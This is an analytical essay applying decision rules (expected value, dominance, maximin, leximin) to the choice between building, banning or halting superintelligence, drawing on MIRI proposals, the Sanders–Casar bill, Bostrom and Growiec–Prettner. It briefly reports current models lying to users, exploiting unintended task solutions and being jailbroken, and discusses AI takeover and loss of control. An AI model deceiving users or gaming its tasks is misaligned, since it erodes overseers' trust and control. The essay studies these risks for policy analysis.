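# Decision rules under deep uncertainty for choosing between aligning and preventing superintelligence

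## The two routes and why their chances of success are disputed

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, and nobody has built it yet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are working towards AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that the field is on course to go well past that point without any robust way of steering the systems it produces. A superintelligent system might cure diseases and make everybody richer, but it might also pursue aims that nobody wanted, and it would be much more capable than the people trying to stop it. Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims acceptable to people, so that they never need to stop it.

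Humanity could respond in roughly three ways. It could develop superintelligence now while trying to align it (Build), adopt a binding ban with no planned end (Prohibit), or stop now, study the problem, and later choose between building and prohibiting (Halt). Many policies fall between these, such as licensing, or one government racing to build superintelligence before its rivals, but these three are enough to show where the decision rules lead to different choices.

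Which route is wise depends heavily on two probabilities. Let p be the probability that alignment would work if developers tried it now, and let h be the probability that a ban or halt would hold once in place. A breach occurs when someone builds superintelligence despite the ban or halt, and its probability is 1 − h. Neither p nor h includes the chance that anyone will build superintelligence in the first case or that governments will agree to a ban in the second, so a person who thinks a ban is politically hopeless can still give it a high h. People would have much less to argue about if they all agreed that p was 0.99, or that p was 0.01 and h was 0.99, but nobody has a well-founded value for either probability.

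### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight popularized the distinction between gambles with known odds, such as roulette, and gambles without them, such as betting on a new industry. He kept the word "risk" for the first kind, and people still call the second Knightian uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, credit the best-known taxonomy to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who published it in 1957. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, those probabilities are completely unknown or even meaningless.

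Deep uncertainty, a newer term from operations research and engineering, describes situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model linking actions to outcomes. They may be able to list several plausible futures but not rank them by likelihood. In worse cases, they know only that they do not know which futures are plausible.

Warren Walker and colleagues proposed in 2003 that uncertainty comes in levels, each further from certainty than the last. The descriptions here follow Mogensen and Thorstad's account, and the examples are only illustrations.

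| Level | What the decision-maker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The outcome of each action | Paying a fixed bill |
| Statistical uncertainty | The possible outcomes and sound statistics about them | A life insurer's claims next year |
| Scenario uncertainty | A range of possible outcomes, but too poor a grasp of the mechanisms to give any one of them a probability | The world economy in fifty years |
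| Recognised ignorance | Neither the relationships nor the statistics, and only a weak basis for drawing up scenarios | The effects of a technology still at the idea stage |
| Total uncertainty | No awareness even of what is missing | None, since anyone who could name one would have left this level |

Statistical uncertainty is roughly what Luce and Raiffa meant by risk, and scenario uncertainty is what they meant by uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level between the two for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single figure. For example, the evidence might justify a doctor in saying that a treatment works in somewhere between 20% and 60% of patients, but not in saying 40%.

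Walker and colleagues also classified uncertainty by its location in a model, which can be the choice of what to include, the equations, the parameters or the data. Much of the dispute over p and h is about the equations, even though p and h look like parameters that more research would gradually estimate more precisely. Measuring one input to AI development more carefully will not by itself settle a disagreement about how AI development works.

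This makes it hard to classify the level of uncertainty about p and h. The outcomes are easy to list, since alignment either works or fails and a ban either holds or gives way. By that measure, the problem is no worse than scenario uncertainty, and someone with firm views about the mechanisms might claim a usable range for each probability. Someone who doubts that anybody can yet describe a superintelligent system well enough to draw up scenarios will class the uncertainty as deeper. The classification matters because some decision rules need a probability for each state, some can work with a range, and some need no probabilities.

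### Why neither number has an anchor

People usually get a trustworthy probability from a long record of similar cases, or from a model that has predicted other things well. There is no record for p, since nobody has ever tried to align a superintelligence. The nearest evidence is the behaviour of present models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, relies heavily on this evidence. Users can still "jailbreak" leading models by wording a request so that the model produces what its developers tried to prevent. Models also exploit unintended solutions to their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts. The paper argues that if developers cannot fix these comparatively easy problems, they are unlikely to solve the hard problem of aligning a superintelligence in time.

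Failures in today's weaker systems are a fair reason to lower one's p, but they don't show how far to lower it, because we don't know how often the same methods would fail fatally in a far more capable system. That gap would remain even if today's models behaved perfectly. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only at levels of capability where people could no longer recover from a mistake. If they are right, the observations that would settle p will come too late to be useful.

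The record for h is a little better. Governments have restricted research into nuclear and chemical weapons, and Scher and colleagues want the members of a future agreement to draw on that experience. But the cases are few and each had its own materials, politics and methods of inspection, so nobody could derive a frequency from them as an insurer does from a mortality table.

There is also no agreed model. The biggest dispute is over what happens when AI systems can do AI research themselves. One possibility is a feedback loop in which AIs build better AIs, producing substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

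In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update", moving its forecasts earlier. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial and deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

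These forecasts are about when superintelligence will arrive, but they also bear on p, the chance that alignment succeeds. A fast feedback loop would leave developers little time to notice and correct mistakes, which lowers p. It would also let a secret project finish before inspectors found it, which lowers h. Someone who changes their mind about this contested mechanism should therefore usually revise both numbers in the same direction. The revision to the forecast was a reasonable response to evidence, an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. But a forecast that shifts this much in one update is a poor basis for policy, and some researchers think that policy should not rest on forecasts of superintelligence at all.

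### How far informed people disagree about p

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the pessimistic end. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction, which puts p very close to zero. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, in a statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

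Scher and colleagues collect several much lower but still alarming figures from other well-placed people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the most cited living scientist, said 20% in 2023. In a survey that year of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey is old by the standards of this field.

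Subtracting these figures from one does not give p, because the people quoted were answering different questions. Suppose a researcher puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence at 50%, and believes that only failed alignment could cause the catastrophe. The chance of failed alignment if someone builds superintelligence is then 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20, so p is 0.8. A second researcher gives the same two estimates but attributes half of the danger to war and deliberate misuse. For that researcher, the chance of failed alignment is 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.10, so p is 0.9.

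The survey question avoids the division because it already assumes that the AI exists. However, a respondent who expects the AI in 2050 may be counting on decades of further work on alignment, whereas p concerns an attempt made now, so the survey may well overstate p. Scholz was judging the current path as a whole, and Christiano's remark gives a deadline but no probability. An average of these views would be hard to interpret because they don't all concern the same event.

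Estimates of the chances of success still differ very widely after accounting for confusion over wording. Some people who have spent their careers on these systems think that building superintelligence now would almost certainly be fatal, while others with access to much the same evidence think it would probably go well. Neither group is obviously confused, and more careful polling would not resolve their disagreement.

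### Whether a ban would hold

Estimates of h are rarer, and most of the detailed thinking comes from people who want a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000, worked for years on technical alignment and then turned towards policy. In their agenda, Barnett and Scher, who both work there, distinguish a halt from the means of achieving one. They call the means an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world stop dangerous AI work on demand. A halt would use it to impose a global moratorium on frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophe. They think reaching such confidence could take decades.

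Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three other futures. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over everyone else's. In a Light-Touch world, private companies operate much as they do today. Under a Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to wreck them. The ratings of danger are Barnett and Scher's own.

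| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship. The halt is rated best or tied for best in every column. But its low rating for loss of control seems to assume that the halt is in place and working. The paper lists "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks and concedes that a halt is not a complete strategy, but the ratings don't account for either point. A row for a halt that collapses after five years would help readers who doubt that one would last.

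The later paper by Scher and colleagues, on an international agreement, comes closer to an answer. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict AI training and some kinds of AI research worldwide. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could look for. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (powerful Nvidia chips that together cost around $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored building. These limits are strict enough to forbid repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

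The paper concludes that the scheme would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if governments implemented it today, which implies a fairly high h, with conditions. Algorithms keep improving, so a given amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed computing threshold would permit increasingly capable models. The agreement would therefore restrict research as well as chips. Research is surely harder to police, since a few people can develop an idea without using much electricity. The paper also warns that hardware may spread and that advances in AI could make monitoring unworkable. Both dangers grow the longer governments wait. It adds that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, but this affects whether a halt is adopted, not h.

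Who joins the ban matters even more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China with no enforcement elsewhere would last until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. So h has a different value for each set of signatories and each length of time, and anyone who quotes a single value should say which ban they mean.

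The value of h also depends partly on what people believe about it. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. If enough developers and governments reason like that, their belief that a ban would fail helps to make it fail. If each of them came to think that the others would comply, they would lose less by complying themselves, and h would rise. Whether a given alignment method works does not depend on people's beliefs in this way. Estimating h therefore partly means estimating everyone else's estimates, which in turn depend on other people's, and it is hard to see what solid evidence could ground them.

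Scher and colleagues accept that a halt under their agreement would give up some benefits of AI, create openings for authoritarian rule, surrender the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and impose losses on industry and financial markets. They still favor it because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. The decision rules differ on how much weight to give such a claim when the 10% is itself disputed.

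### A freeze joined to a ban

The choice is already before the US Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 (S. 5493) on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The permanent part of the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors' press release as reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, defines this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, gives a lower threshold, covering systems that match or exceed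 people across a broad range of domains or tasks. Some would say that today's models already meet it. Even the press release's definition covers much more than AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually everything.

The temporary part is a freeze on other advanced systems. The Standard reports that the House text generally applies the freeze to AI trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (ten times the ceiling in the MIRI agreement) and that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold each year. Until the new department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. After that, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute such models, and the department could order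 a dangerous system offline. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

This plan is closer to Prohibit than to Halt, even though it contains a pause. The pause applies to lesser systems, and when it ends, the ban on superintelligence remains. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but the plan does not specify when to reconsider it or what evidence would justify doing so. The MIRI agreement, by contrast, is a Halt with a very long horizon. It is presented as one form that a prohibition could take, but it is meant to last only until people can build superintelligence safely.

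Because an American law would not stop a Chinese laboratory, the bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls against superintelligence anywhere in the world. Its h therefore depends largely on diplomacy that has not happened yet.

Neither bill has become law. Both were still in committee in November, and they will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported on 2 December that Sanders plans to reintroduce the legislation in the session that starts in January. In September, with Republicans controlling Congress, the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, but the bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Donald Trump told the United Nations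 in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", though Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, which quotes him, notes that he seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI in general.

### What a decision rule does

Legislators who vote on such a bill will have to choose without knowing p or h. A decision rule is a procedure for making such choices consistently. It takes a set of options A, a set of states S (the ways the world might be, for all the chooser knows), and a payoff u(a, s) for each option a in each state s. Some rules also take probabilities over S. The rule then returns a subset of A.

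Each state in this decision specifies whether alignment would work if developers tried it now and whether a ban would hold if governments adopted one. Stating these facts as conditionals keeps them the same whichever option people pick, so choosing Prohibit does not change whether alignment would have worked. The chooser then only has to say how good or bad each option would be in each state.

Listing the options and the possible states of the world is at least half the work, because a decision rule cannot supply any that its user forgot. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that philosophers mostly study how to solve a decision problem that somebody has already framed, while specialists in deep uncertainty put much of their effort into the framing.

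If the rule returns only one option, that option is the choice. If it returns several, all of them are permissible, and the chooser may take any of them or look for another reason to choose among them. Returning all three options is a legitimate result, though not a very helpful one.

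## The choice as a payoff table, and what expected value recommends

The payoff table has four states, because alignment would either work or fail and a ban or halt would either hold or fail. With three options, that makes twelve payoffs, each scored from 0, for extinction or a permanent loss of control, to 100, for an aligned superintelligence.

| Option | Alignment would work, ban would hold | Alignment would work, ban would fail | Alignment would fail, ban would hold | Alignment would fail, ban would fail |
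|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Prohibit | 60 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Halt | 90 | 45 | 50 | 0 |

These numbers are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic. Giving a lasting ban 60 means being indifferent between that ban for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of aligned superintelligence and a 40% chance of extinction. Someone who prefers the ban to this gamble would give it more than 60, and someone who prefers the gamble would give it less.

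### Where the entries come from

Build's payoffs depend only on alignment, because under Build nobody adopts a ban that could hold or fail.

Prohibit has a payoff of 60 in every state where the ban holds. Humanity survives, but people go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, and they live under whatever apparatus enforces the ban. If the ban fails in a world where alignment would have worked, the payoff is 30, because the builder is then likely to be a secret project or an uncooperative state, which might skimp on alignment or keep the benefits for itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is sceptical of long bans, lists covert programmes and a shift of the work to less scrupulous developers among the ways a pause could backfire (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). If alignment and the ban both fail, the payoff is 0.

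Halt gets 90 if the halt holds and alignment would have worked. Researchers would presumably discover this and governments would lift the halt, so the ten points lost reflect the delay and the chance that a temporary halt becomes permanent. If alignment would have worked but the halt is breached, the payoff is 45, which is higher than under Prohibit because the eventual builder could use the alignment research done during the halt. If alignment would fail and the halt is breached, the payoff is 0, assuming the breach comes before the research has solved anything.

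Halt scores 50 in the case where the halt holds and alignment would have failed if tried at once. This is the average of three outcomes, if they are equally likely. The researchers may conclude that building is still too dangerous, so the ban continues (60). They may find a method that works and build later (90). Or they may approve a system they wrongly believe to be aligned (0).

### Dominance

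One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Almost everybody accepts that a dominated option is a bad choice, and we can rule it out without probabilities, so checking for dominance is the natural place to start under deep uncertainty.

None of the three options dominates another. Build beats both of the others wherever alignment would work, and loses to both where alignment would fail and a ban would hold. Halt nearly dominates Prohibit, since it does better in both states where alignment would work and equally badly where both alignment and the ban would fail. But where alignment would fail and the ban would hold, Halt scores 50 and Prohibit scores 60. That gap comes entirely from the chance of mistaken approval. If that chance were one in five instead of one in three, with the rest split equally between a continued ban and later success,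 Halt's score would rise to 60 and it would dominate Prohibit.

The comparison also assumes that a halt and a ban are equally likely to hold. A halt might be easier to keep because the signatories expect it to end, or harder because it maintains a community of practicing experts, some of whom could cheat.

### The expected-value threshold

The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state. The expected-value rule picks the option with the largest sum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a strong defence of the rule in the 1940s, when they proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected value on some payoff scale. Their result covers gambles that can't be repeated, such as one that risks human extinction. People often defend the rule on the grounds that it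 gives the highest average payoff over many gambles, but that argument offers little support in such a case. The von Neumann–Morgenstern result does, however, take the probabilities as given.

Suppose that p (the probability that alignment would work) and h (the probability that a ban or halt would hold) are independent. Build's expected value is then 100p. Prohibit gets 60 whenever the ban holds, which contributes 60h, and 30 when the ban fails but alignment would work, which contributes 30p(1 − h). So Build beats Prohibit when

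100p > 60h + 30p(1 − h)

70p + 30ph > 60h

p > 60h / (70 + 30h).

Halt's expected value is 45p + 50h − 5ph. By the same steps, Build beats Halt when p exceeds 50h/(55 + 5h), and Halt beats Prohibit when p exceeds 10h/(15 + 25h).

| h | Build beats Prohibit if p is above | Build beats Halt if p is above | Halt beats Prohibit if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
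| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The thresholds rise with h because a ban that will probably fail has little value, so Build can have the higher expected value even when alignment is unlikely. Developers who join the race because they expect it to go ahead without them are reasoning roughly this way.

Halt has the highest expected value across a fairly wide range of probabilities, between those that favor Prohibit and those that favor Build. With p at 0.4 and h at 0.5, Halt scores 42, Build 40 and Prohibit 36, so a debate limited to Build and Prohibit would leave out the best option. But the width of this range depends on how often the researchers approve the wrong system. With h at 0.5, the range disappears if Halt's payoff of 50 falls below about 35, which happens when the chance of mistaken approval rises slightly above one half and the other two outcomes stay equally likely.

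People with extreme views about p hardly need to know h. If p is 0.05, Prohibit has the highest expected value for any h above about 0.09, and if p is 0.8, Build has the highest for any h up to about 0.95. Serious people hold both views. For anyone in between, the best choice depends on both p and h, the two numbers that have no firm basis for an estimate. Some philosophers and decision theorists conclude that nobody should use single probabilities here.

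The assumption that alignment and a ban succeed or fail independently matters much less. A fast feedback loop in AI research would make both more likely to fail, so their outcomes are probably correlated to some extent. Suppose h is 0.5, and the chance that alignment works is 0.1 above its average in worlds where a ban would hold and 0.1 below it in worlds where a ban would fail. The threshold between Build and Prohibit then falls only from 0.35 to 0.34.

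Lowering the worst payoff would matter more. Extinction and permanent loss of control both score 0, but some kinds of lost control, such as inescapable servitude, might be worse than extinction. If failed alignment scored −40 instead of 0, the threshold at h = 0.5 would rise from 0.35 to 0.48.

### Bostrom's 97%

The payoff of 60 for a lasting ban is at least as disputable as p and h. Bostrom, who did much to make extinction from AI a respectable worry, now argues that a world without superintelligence is far worse than people assume. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes radically. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette.

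His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he takes the average person to have 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone immediately with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

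(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x below about 97%.

In this model, "never" means a ban that cannot fail, so h is 1. The chance of failure is x, so p is 1 − x, and launching raises life expectancy whenever p is above about 3%. A lasting ban is worth 40/1,400 as much as aligned superintelligence, so on the payoff table's scale, Prohibit's payoff falls from 60 to about 3.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀). Making life twice as good raises the limit on x only from 97% to 98.6%, because the extra years alone already bring it close to 100%. The number of extra years matters far more. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 and left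 quality unchanged, the limit would fall to 33%.

The model also treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40, and Bostrom accepts that most people don't feel this way. Few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. He later adds a standard correction for diminishing returns, using a strength from health economics. With fixed lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, that correction lowers the limit only to about 93%. His richer models, which are about when to launch rather than whether to launch, often favour a short delay.

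### The critics and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom restricts the analysis to the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts people who might come to exist. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the restriction especially odd coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to persuade people that the far future matters.

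Häggström also complains that the model counts welfare and mostly ignores what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would be baffled rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Overriding that response for people's own good would be a kind of paternalism. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he calls Bostrom's silence about consent elitist.

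Readers of the web forum where Bostrom posted the paper raised similar objections. One was that people also want their children to flourish and the world not to end, which a count of their own life-years leaves out. Several readers thought 40 years was too pessimistic a baseline, because medicine might extend life considerably without superintelligence. Another argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

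The sharpest objection came from a reader and concerns a footnote in which Bostrom writes that x can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. The model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everybody dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, but for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the first is worse because it probably leaves nobody to have descendants.

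Bostrom replied that the model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology proceed, even if the numbers are the same. The reader answered that the same comparison applies to the more elaborate models, using whatever risk remains at their recommended launch date. The reader seems right, although Bostrom's point about the moral difference would still apply.

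Bostrom replied to the complaint about future people that he was working out what one moral view implies. He does not endorse that view as the whole truth, though he said it might be part of a more plausible one. He also argued that governments already act more as though they serve their present citizens than as though they serve everyone who might ever live. Some readers agreed, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Others replied that discounting future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. On consent, he said that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it.

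Häggström suspects a "motte-and-bailey" in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when attacked. Bostrom conceded on the forum that people may well quote the paper that way. The paper's conclusion states that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". But it also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that the analogy holds only if no one but people now alive counts.

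The consent objection is about who may choose, so it would rule out an option rather than change its payoff. Better medicine raises the payoff of a lasting ban, but not by enough on its own. Even if people could expect to live another 140 years without superintelligence, Bostrom's limit on acceptable risk would be 90%. The objection about future generations matters more, because it can push that limit close to zero.

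### Counting future generations

A small change to Bostrom's inequality shows how. Suppose that the existence of future generations is worth F extra years for each person now alive, and that they will exist unless superintelligence kills everyone. Launching is then better when

(1 − x)(1,400 + F) > 40 + F,

or x < 1,360/(1,400 + F). With F at 1,400, which puts all of posterity on a par with one's own long life, the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 49%. With F at 10,000 it is 12%.

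Bostrom's earlier work implies a much larger F. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This is true only if the future holds at least 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million for every person now alive. If each life lasts 70 years, the acceptable risk is below 0.002%.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea that extinction carries this extraordinary weight to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003). Bostrom showed there that very long delays can in theory be best from an impersonal standpoint if they reduce existential risk.

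But this calculation assumes that F is the same with or without superintelligence, and the result depends mostly on that assumption. If aligned superintelligence made the whole future twice as good, by making lives happier or letting far more people live, the comparison would be (1 − x) × 2F > F once F is very large. The acceptable risk would then be 50% however many people the future holds, because F cancels out and only the ratio between the values of the two futures matters.

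Counting future generations makes extinction much worse, but it also increases the loss from never building superintelligence. A lasting ban should score close to 100 for someone who thinks a future without superintelligence would be nearly as good, but far below 60 for someone who thinks a permanent ban would waste most of humanity's potential. The second person has a strong reason to prefer Halt, which allows superintelligence to be built later.

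### What a planner would give up

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) try to estimate this ratio in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner who adds up humanity's welfare over all future time, giving later years somewhat less weight. The planner can accept ordinary growth of 1.75% a year or let AI take over the economy, which raises growth to around 30% a year if the AI is aligned and kills everyone immediately if it isn't. The planner is indifferent between the two options when the risk that everyone dies equals 1 − W₀/W_A, where W₀ is welfare with ordinary growth and W_A is welfare with an aligned AI in charge.

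Their preferred assumptions give a maximum acceptable risk of 0.28% (one passage of the paper misprints it as 0.0028%). On the payoff table's scale, this gives a world without AI takeover a value of 99.7, while Bostrom's figures give a lasting ban a value of about 3.

The gap comes mainly from which losses each model includes. Bostrom treats ordinary deaths as the only loss from going without superintelligence. Growiec and Prettner count humanity's consumption, so humanity's survival matters but individual deaths along the way add no further loss. They agree that an AI that reduced other extinction risks would make the gamble more attractive, but leave this out of their main estimates.

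The result also depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. Growiec and Prettner measure the welfare from consumption C as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where a higher θ means faster diminishing returns, and θ = 1 stands for the logarithm of C. If θ is above 1, welfare can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, the results are as follows.

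| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (preferred) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5 because most studies of individual behaviour put θ above 1. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether a number describing how people smooth their spending over time also describes how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

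Their 0.28% has another weakness. The published thresholds imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the bare subsistence level, at which the formula sets welfare to zero. With θ at 1.5, people would already have more than 99% of the welfare that consumption could give them, so even very large growth would add almost nothing. A ratio of 50 seems more realistic for an ordinary person in a rich country. With that change alone, the formulas give an acceptable risk of about 9%, which is still far below Bostrom's 97% but about thirty times their estimate.

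Greater concern for the future can make the planner more or less cautious, depending on θ. With θ at 1, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%, because a patient planner cares more about centuries of faster growth. With θ at 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. As in the calculation with F, the result depends on how much better the future would be with superintelligence.

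Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make a risky AI safe if nobody can stop its development. With θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This result is less sensitive to the starting level of consumption, since starting at 50 times subsistence only reduces the figure to about 75%. In an economy growing by 30% a year, giving up 87.5% would leave people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. Even with a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption. Current spending on AI safety is far below that, so the case for spending more does not depend on who is right about the ban.

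The choice between Build and Prohibit depends on the payoff of a ban that holds. If that payoff is v and the other entries stay the same, Build beats Prohibit when p exceeds vh/(70 + 30h).

| Source of the ban's value | v | Threshold for p at h = 0.3 | At h = 0.5 | At h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's life expectancies | 2.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1 | 54.6 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
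| The illustrative table | 60 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1.5 | 99.7 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

When p and h are both 0.5, Build has a higher expected value than Prohibit in every row except the last. Two people could therefore agree on both probabilities, apply the same rule correctly, and still vote differently on a ban.

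## Choosing by the worst case

People who distrust every figure for p and h can still compare the worst that each option might bring. Around 1940 the statistician Abraham Wald turned this idea into a rule for decisions under uncertainty, borrowing from game theory and treating nature as an opponent. The rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In symbols, it picks the option a for which

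min u(a, s), taken over all states s in S,

is highest. Its user only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst, so nobody needs to settle whether a lasting ban deserves 60 points or 55.

Maximin can't be used to choose among the three options in the payoff table, because each has a worst payoff of 0. Every option ends in extinction or a permanent loss of control if alignment and a ban would both fail.

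*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) notes that no action removes every risk of extinction, since even a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy could end humanity at any moment. Under maximin, people should therefore do whatever is best on the assumption that the end is near, which Bostrom takes to mean that everyone should start partying. The tie in the table is also fragile. If a doomed ban gave people ten more years before the breach, Prohibit and Halt might deserve 1 instead of 0 in that state, and maximin would rank both above Build because of that single point.

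### Two ways to break the tie

The usual fix is leximin (lexicographic maximin), which compares the worst outcomes first, then the second-worst if those tie, and so on.

| Option | Worst | Second-worst | Third-worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 45 | 50 | 90 |
| Prohibit | 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Build | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The second-worst payoffs settle the matter, and leximin ranks Halt first, Prohibit second and Build last.

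The other repair is to exclude the state in which both alignment and the ban fail, as too implausible to guide policy. The worst remaining payoffs are 45 for Halt, 30 for Prohibit and 0 for Build, which gives the same order. But the excluded state does not seem implausible. If p and h are both 0.5 and independent, its probability is one in four. Yudkowsky and Soares, who put p close to zero, would have to consider it almost as likely as a breach of the ban.

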